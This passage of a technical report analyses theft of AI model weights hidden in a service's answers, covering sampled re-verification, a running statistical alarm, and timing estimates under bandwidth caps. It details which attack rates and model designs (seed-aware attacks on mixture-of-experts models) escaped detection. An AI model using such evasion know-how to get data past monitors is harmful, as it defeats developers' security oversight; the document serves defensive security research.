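### Fast, slow and intermediate thefts

The developer can check a small random sample of answers rather than every one. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day, at 2 KB per answer, sends 500 million answers. If a thief replaces one answer in a hundred with pieces of the weights, 460 random checks, or about one per million answers, give a 99% chance of finding at least one replaced answer.

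A theft that replaces most of the answers would be caught almost at once. Replacing fewer answers delays detection but also sends the data more slowly. If the developer checks one answer in 10,000, the thief can replace about 46,000 answers before the chance of being caught reaches 99%. At 2 KB each, those answers hold 92 MB, which is a tiny part of a large model but might be enough for an adapter. The total is the same whether the theft takes an hour or a year, so slowing down doesn't help a thief who sends answers the check would clearly reject.

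Slow theft is harder to detect because the thief stays within the variation that uncompromised machines produce. The limit on bits per token still applies, but no single answer can prove theft, so the developer has to combine weak evidence from many answers.

### What the developer has to trust

Verification moves much of the burden of security from the servers that answer customers to a smaller system that checks them. The scheme depends on several conditions:

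- The checking machines run the correct program and an honest copy of the model.
- The log contains every answer exactly as it left, and nobody can change it afterwards.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which answers the machines will check.
- The intruder can't choose or influence the seeds.
- No other route is open, such as the timing of messages, a backup or a storage drive.

The checking machines also hold the weights, so an attacker could steal the weights from them too. But they have very little to send out. If they check 50,000 answers a day and report one yes or no for each, the reports come to about 6 KB a day. The developer can therefore set an extremely low cap on their outbound bandwidth or disconnect them most of the time. The machines don't have to be fast, so their software can be simpler and easier to inspect.

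In theory, cryptography could remove the need for a second copy of the weights. A server can attach a mathematical proof that it ran the right model, and another computer can check the proof without having the model. *Seal, Then Sample* reports one full run for Llama-2-70B. Calculating and proving a single answer took about 13.9 hours, which is far too slow for a public service, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. The proof was also only a spot check, covering five of the calculation's 163 pieces.

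Verification can also help a developer find servers that use the wrong settings or a damaged copy of the model, since their answers will fail to match too. *DiFR* describes a second version of the check that compares the model's internal calculations instead of its choice of words. This version doesn't need the seed and can reveal some faults within a handful of tokens. Finding ordinary bugs could justify much of the system's cost, since most companies will have far more bugs than attempted thefts.

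### Adding up evidence over many answers

Rinberg's team left open how a developer should combine the scores of many tokens into a decision. If the check wrongly marks 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous, it will mark about seven tokens in roughly 250 answers (70,000 tokens). An alarm that goes off at the first marked token will therefore eventually go off on nearly every honest server.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, used the earlier rule as a running alarm on four models. It flagged 98% to 100% of honest streams of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, because the model ranked all the altered tokens highly and the rule therefore classed them as suspicious at most. Using the rule this way was their own choice, and the original team had never claimed it would work as a running alarm.

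Their replacement checks whole answers. The presence of a mismatch is of little use by itself, since 41% to 87% of honest answers contained at least one. A better clue is the margin by which the expected token should have won. If "lake" should have beaten "river" by 0.0001, a mismatch means little, but if it should have won by 2, rounding error is an unlikely explanation. For each of seven margins, the test records whether the answer contains a mismatch with at least that margin.

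The developer first measures how often each of these events happens on honest servers. After that, the test works like a series of bets that the event will happen more often than it should. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the program multiplies it by:

1 + *λ* × (*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, *q* is the highest rate that the developer considers possible on an honest server, and *λ* is the size of the bet. Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5. The evidence is multiplied by 5.5 when the event happens and by 0.5 when it doesn't. On an honest server the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence isn't expected to grow. If an attack raises the rate to 60%, the evidence typically doubles with each answer.

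The program sets each bet using only earlier answers, and bets nothing if those answers show no excess of mismatches. It averages the evidence from the seven margins and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. Evidence from one margin could trigger the alarm alone if it reached 1,400, which would take about ten answers in the example.

By a known theorem about fair bets, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the betting goes on. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that they measured the honest rates too low, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1% over an unlimited time. The developer can check the evidence after every answer without increasing this risk.

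The guarantee assumes that the model, hardware, software and mix of customer prompts stay the same as during calibration. The developer also has to be sure that the servers had not been compromised when they were calibrated. A software update, a new group of customers or an attacker who chooses prompts carefully could break these assumptions, so in practice the developer would have to recalibrate often.

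### What the new test caught and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested attackers with and without access to the seed. Only the attacker with the seed can tell which token the checking machine will expect, so that attacker can imitate the normal pattern of mismatches much more closely. The table shows the results within 250 answers. The last two columns refer to the highest of three rates tested for the attacker with the seed.

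| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Median answers before alarm, attacker without the seed | Rate of attacker with the seed, bits per token | Streams flagged at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The test flagged every stream from the attacker without the seed and raised no false alarms. For each setting, the researchers made 1,000 streams by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 answers, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be from 1,000 separate trials.

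The better-informed attacker did well against the last two models, which are mixture-of-experts models. They had three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two, perhaps because a small rounding error can send a token to a different expert. These extra mismatches made the attacker's harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that the design is the cause, but the result is worrying because many of the largest open models use this design. Even on the other two models, slower attacks often went undetected. The test caught every stream on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token but only 5.6% at 0.010.

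Some of these attacks might not go undetected for long on a real service, which can send 250 answers in a fraction of a second. An attack that causes even slightly more mismatches than the test allows will eventually produce enough evidence to be detected, but checking more answers won't expose one that stays below the allowed rate. The allowed rates in the experiment were fairly generous because the researchers measured them on only 125 answers per model. By their formula, an event that never occurred in those answers could still occur in up to 5.6% of honest ones. With 12,500 answers, this limit would fall to about 0.06%, so a company with plenty of honest traffic could probably build a more sensitive test.

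The developer can also keep the seed away from the servers that run the model. A separate trusted machine could make the random choice of each token, or release the random numbers only as the server needs them. This would leave a well-informed attacker no better off than an uninformed one, but it would require extra communication for every token. Rinberg's team expected this overhead to be small compared with running the model. The attacks in the follow-up also needed the service to send customers the model's token probabilities. Anthropic's main interface doesn't offer these, and other companies are withdrawing them. Hidden data is harder to recover without the probabilities, but recovery may still be possible.

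None of this protects small secrets, such as the key to an encrypted copy of the weights. At 0.03 bits per token, sending a 256-bit key takes about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Even the attacker without the seed could in principle have sent more than 256 bits through Qwen3-30B-A3B before the alarm, which typically came at 14 answers.

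## How many days a theft would take

A theft is fastest when the thief uses all the outbound bandwidth that the weight store's cap allows. It can take years if the thief uses so little that nobody notices. The examples below use a model with one trillion parameters unless they give another size.

### Taking all the traffic at once

The table shows how long four possible payloads would take to send under two caps. The first cap, 1 TB a day, is Rinberg's guess in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* at how much text OpenAI sends its customers. The second, 90 GB a day, is enough for the same text after good compression.

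| Bits per parameter | Payload | At 1 TB a day | At 90 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 2 days | 22 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 12 hours | 5.6 days |
| 2.5 | 313 GB | 7.5 hours | 3.5 days |
| 1.15, repaired by retraining | 144 GB | 3.5 hours | 1.6 days |

The last row assumes that this much compression would degrade a trillion-parameter model no more than it did a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which nobody has tested.

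Compressing the weights roughly cancels the benefit of compressing the answers. The theft takes 2 days if neither is compressed. Compressing the answers about elevenfold raises that to 22 days, which is what a developer would expect if it forgot that the thief can compress too. If the thief also compresses the weights about fourteenfold, the theft might take only 1.6 days.

Rinberg's own worst-case times have this problem. For a 1 TB model and 1 TB of answers a day, he estimated 10 days with the best lossless compression of the answers and 20 days if the model also rewrites them to be shorter. The ten-bit method would raise this to 250 days if it worked for every answer. All three times are for sending the full 1 TB. If the model is stored at 16 bits per parameter, a 1.15-bit copy is only 72 GB, and the times fall to 17 hours, 1.4 days and 18 days.

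Larger models take proportionally longer to steal. A reader of Rinberg's post, citing Elon Musk, put xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 at 3 trillion parameters and the planned Grok-5 at 6 trillion. At 1.15 bits per parameter and 90 GB a day, these would take 4.8 and 9.6 days. But a busier service also needs a higher cap. The 2026 estimate for OpenAI's API was 4.3 TB of text a day, or about 390 GB compressed. At that rate, a 144 GB payload would take nine hours.

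The cap must also cover the combined traffic from the whole weight store. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and has each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. For the smallest payload in the table, each server would send 14 MB, and could finish before anyone has read the first alert.

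The times in the table also assume that the stolen data takes up all the outbound bandwidth, which would cut off customers' answers for hours or days. A more realistic estimate counts only what a thief could send without delaying any customers. In the earlier example of a sending allowance, 108 GB could leave each day over the long run, and customers needed 90 GB of that on average. A thief limited to the remaining 18 GB a day would need 8 days for the 144 GB copy and 111 days for the full 2 TB.

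### Using only a small share

Brown and colleagues modelled a more careful thief, who controls the servers and also has many customer accounts. The servers hide pieces of the weights in the answers to those accounts. The number of days is:

*T* = (*M* × *c*) ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*)

The researchers chose values for a model roughly like GPT-4:

- *M*, the size of the weights, is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 TB. This is 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each.
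- *c*, the compression ratio, is 1/32.
- *E*, the data sent to each user per day, is 240,000 bits for text. This is ten pages of 500 words.
- *N*, the number of accounts the thief uses each day, is at most 200,000. The researchers started from 100 million daily users and assumed that a thief could control 0.2% of them without attracting attention.
- *s*, the share of each answer that can hold hidden data, is at most 10%.

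With text alone, the thief receives 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 MB. The full weights would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. Compressed 32-fold, they would take 188 days. The table adds other kinds of output, assuming one picture a day and half an hour each of speech and video.

| What the average user receives | Data per user per day | Full weights | Compressed 32-fold |
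|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and pictures | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, pictures and speech | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues wrote in their abstract that compression could shorten a theft "from months to days", which describes the second row. Compression shortens the theft from years to months for a service that sends only text, and from days to hours for one that sends a lot of speech.

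The assumption of 32-fold compression is also optimistic for the thief, because it leaves 0.5 bits per parameter, slightly less than in any copy the researchers tested on questions. At the better-supported 1.15 bits, the theft would take 431 days with text alone and 8.5 days with pictures.

All 100 million users together would receive 3 TB of text a day. A thief who could use all of it would have the uncompressed weights in 29 hours. The patient thief is much slower because he uses only 10% of the answers to 0.2% of the users, which is one five-thousandth of the traffic.

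### The chance of getting away with it

Brown and colleagues assumed that the developer has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, so the chance that a thief who needs *T* days finishes undetected is (1 − *p*)^*T*. They set *p* at 0.1%. For a text service, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. With pictures, it rises only from 89% to 99.6%.

The 0.1% value is a guess that is pessimistic for the defender. At that value, half of all thefts would go unnoticed for 693 days or longer. The researchers called the figure highly situational and assumed that the thief would keep activity low enough to stay near it.

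If the daily chance of detection stays constant however much data is sent, the thief should always send as much as possible and finish early. The researchers acknowledged that the model leaves out the effect of the thief's activity on detection. If every gigabyte sent instead adds the same small risk, sending twice as fast doubles the daily risk but halves the number of days, so speed makes almost no difference to the thief's chances, and only a smaller payload improves them. If the risk rises faster than the volume, as it would with an alarm that ignores small amounts, the thief does better by sending slowly.

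The other inputs are also uncertain. In the estimate, every user receives the same amount of output, but real customers vary enormously, and a thief might receive more output through one large corporate account than through thousands of ordinary ones. The 10% share may be too high for text, because it corresponds to 4.8 hidden bits per word, while the text in the compression experiments had only about 1.4 unpredictable bits per token, or roughly 1.9 per word. At that rate, the theft would take about 480 days instead of 188.

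### With verification

Re-running a sample of the answers on trusted machines reduces how much data a thief can hide in them. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that, for a service sending 1 TB a day, this would extend the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200.

This estimate also uses the uncompressed size. A 1 TB file holds 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each, and compressing them to 1.15 bits each cuts the theft from 200 days to about 14. If the developer stores the model at 4 bits per parameter, the same file holds 2 trillion parameters, and the theft takes 58 days after the same compression.

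Under these assumptions, verification limits the thief to at most about 5 GB a day, or 0.5% of the traffic. For the trillion-parameter model, stealing the full 2 TB would take 400 days, the 2.5-bit copy 63 days and the 1.15-bit copy 29 days. Compressing the answers as well doesn't lengthen these times by much, because verification limits the hidden data per token and compression doesn't change the number of tokens. A developer therefore can't multiply the elevenfold benefit of compression by the 200-fold benefit of verification.

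With the hostile prompts tested in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, the 29 days would fall to between 9 and 17.

However, the 5 GB a day is spread over every answer the service sends, and the thief has to receive those answers. A thief who received only the answers sent to 0.2% of users, the share that Brown and colleagues allowed, would get 10 MB a day and need 39 years for the 144 GB copy. Verification therefore protects the weights much better if outgoing answers can reach only the customers who asked for them and no single customer receives a large part of the total.

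### Evidence that builds up later

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a running alarm on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a service sending 1 TB a day, the fastest attack the alarm missed would take out 1.9 GB a day, enough to steal 144 GB in 76 days. But in the experiment, 250 answers contained only about 270 bytes of hidden data, so a thief would have to repeat the attack more than 500 million times to get all 144 GB.

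Over that many answers, even a small excess of suspicious mismatches becomes detectable. For example, if the developer allows 10% of answers to contain one and the attack raises the rate to 10.5%, then by the test's formula the alarm would typically go off after something like 100,000 answers. If the developer checks 50,000 a day, that would take about two days, long before the theft was complete.

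But if the attack raises the rate only from 5% to 9.9%, the test may never detect it. A lower allowed rate would slow the thief further. At 0.01 bits per token, the lowest rate tested on Qwen3-32B, the same theft would take about 230 days.

An attacker who doesn't know the seed could send about 0.12 bits per token on the same model, enough to steal the 144 GB copy in 19 days. But on a busy service, the alarm would typically go off within seconds.

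### How quickly companies notice intruders

No one has published figures on how long companies take to detect the theft of model weights. Reported detection times for other intrusions vary with the type of attacker and with who collects the data.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, the time from break-in to detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network, averaged 393 days.

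*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) described a widening difference between criminals, who try to do their damage quickly, and spies, who try to stay hidden. The spies often break into routers and other network equipment that security software doesn't monitor. This is a particular concern for a bandwidth cap, because the same kind of equipment may enforce the cap.

In three types of cases analysed by Sophos (2025), criminals took a median of 73 hours from the start of an attack to remove data. The victims typically detected the attack 2.7 hours after the removal. Sophos (2026) reported a median dwell time of three days. In the fastest attacks reported in Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), criminals removed data 72 minutes after entry.

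Detection after 2.7 hours would come in time to stop the fastest theft in the first table, which takes 3.5 hours, with only 0.8 hours to spare. Detecting a theft of weights may take longer, however. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers, who wanted a payment. A thief who wants to use a model has no reason to tell the victim. In addition, 79% of the data removals in the 2026 report by Sophos happened outside business hours, when fewer people are available to act on an alarm.

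A daily chance of detection calculated from the median dwell times can replace the 0.1% in the model by Brown and colleagues. If half of all intrusions are detected within 14 days, and the daily chance is constant, it is 4.8%. With a median of 122 days, it is 0.57%. The table shows the thief's chance of finishing undetected.

| Theft from the Brown model | 0.1% a day | Espionage median, 122 days | Overall median, 14 days |
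|---|---|---|---|
| Text, full weights (6,000 days) | 0.2% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Text, compressed (188 days) | 83% | 34% | Under 0.1% |
| Pictures, full weights (118 days) | 89% | 51% | 0.3% |
| Pictures, compressed (3.7 days) | 99.6% | 98% | 83% |

Compression matters most in the picture case if the developer detects intruders at the overall median rate, raising the thief's chance of success from almost nothing to 83%. At that detection rate, even a compressed theft from a text service usually fails, but a spy would still succeed about a third of the time.

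These chances are rough. Dwell time includes the days an intruder spends reaching the weights, so some of it has already passed when the transfer starts. Mandiant's figures also leave out intruders nobody ever found. But a developer that closely watches a small number of outbound routes may be much better at catching a theft than an ordinary company.

The developer would have to limit the thief to 1.2 GB a day for the 144 GB copy to take as long as the median espionage case. The thief would still have an even chance of finishing. Cutting that chance to 10% would require the copy to take 3.3 times as long, which lowers the limit to about 360 MB a day. RAND's example limit for SL4, 100 GB a year for a 2 TB model, is about 270 MB a day and would meet the 10% target.

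A slow theft can outlast the developer's logs. Mandiant warned that many companies delete their logs after 90 days, which can prevent them from finding out how a long intrusion began. At that retention period, the records of the first half of a 188-day theft would be gone by the end. A developer that discovered the intruder might not be able to tell whether a tenth or nine tenths of the model had left. Daily totals of outbound data for each account and destination take up little space, so the developer could keep them for years.

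### From detection to response

A theft can continue after it is detected. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives IBM's latest averages for data breaches as 183 days to identify one and another 64 to contain it. These are much longer than Mandiant's median, partly because a few very long cases can greatly raise an average.

A developer can save the weights by stopping the outgoing data, even before it contains the whole intrusion. This takes minutes if someone on duty has the authority to disconnect a commercial service, but it could take hours if that person first has to convince several executives. At 1 TB a day, the thief takes another 42 GB each hour, more than a quarter of the 144 GB payload, compared with under 4 GB an hour at 90 GB a day. A low cap is therefore also useful after the alarm, because it gives staff time to check whether the alarm is real.

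### How fast a stolen model loses value

Rinberg and colleagues noted that a model stolen over months or years might no longer be valuable by the end. They didn't estimate how fast the value falls, which probably depends on what the thief wants.

For a company that wants to sell access to a stolen model, the model's value comes mostly from its lead over models that anyone can buy or download. If this value halves every six months, a theft lasting 29 days would leave the thief with about 90% of the original value, one lasting 188 days with 49%, one lasting 400 days with 22%, and one lasting 6,000 days with almost none of it. The six-month figure is only an illustration, but at that rate a delay of a few weeks protects the model only if someone uses the time to stop the thief.

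The danger from misuse may fall more slowly than the model's commercial value. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so two years later, even if newer models have made it commercially worthless. A model that is good at finding software flaws may lose its advantage sooner, as defenders use better models to fix those flaws. In both cases, the theft adds little danger once a public model has the same abilities.

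Delay can also make the theft impossible to finish. If the developer replaces the model after a year, a thief who needed 400 days has to find another copy or start again on the new model. This works only if the developer also deletes or locks away the old weights, including backups.

### Which assumption matters most

The table starts from the 188-day compressed text theft and changes one input at a time. The last column gives the ratio of the longest resulting time to the shortest.

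| Input | Range | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Output sent by the protected servers | Text only, or text, pictures and speech | About 1,000 |
| Share of traffic that reaches the thief | 0.2% to 100% | 500 |
| Output sent by the protected servers | Text only, or text and pictures | 51 |
| Hidden data per word | 4.8 bits, or about 0.11 with verification | About 40 |
| Number of parameters | 400 billion to 2.8 trillion | 7 |
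| Bits per parameter in the stolen copy | 2.5 to 0.5 | 5 |

The kind of output affects the length of a theft most. Brown and colleagues also suggested producing pictures and sound on separate servers. In their model, moving picture generation would lengthen the theft of compressed weights from 3.7 to 188 days. The developer wouldn't have to change the weights or slow down any customer's text.

The thief's share of the traffic is almost as important, and harder to estimate from outside. A developer can limit that share by capping each account's traffic, checking who its largest customers are, and making sure that answers go only to their intended recipients.

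If a developer already plans for the theft of a 2.5-bit copy, further compression shortens the theft by a smaller factor than the headline compression ratios. Compressing to the well-supported 1.15 bits shortens it by a factor of 2.2, and compressing to the 0.5 bits in the Brown model shortens it by a factor of 5. A developer that plans for the full 16-bit file could overestimate how long the theft would take by a factor of 14 to 32.
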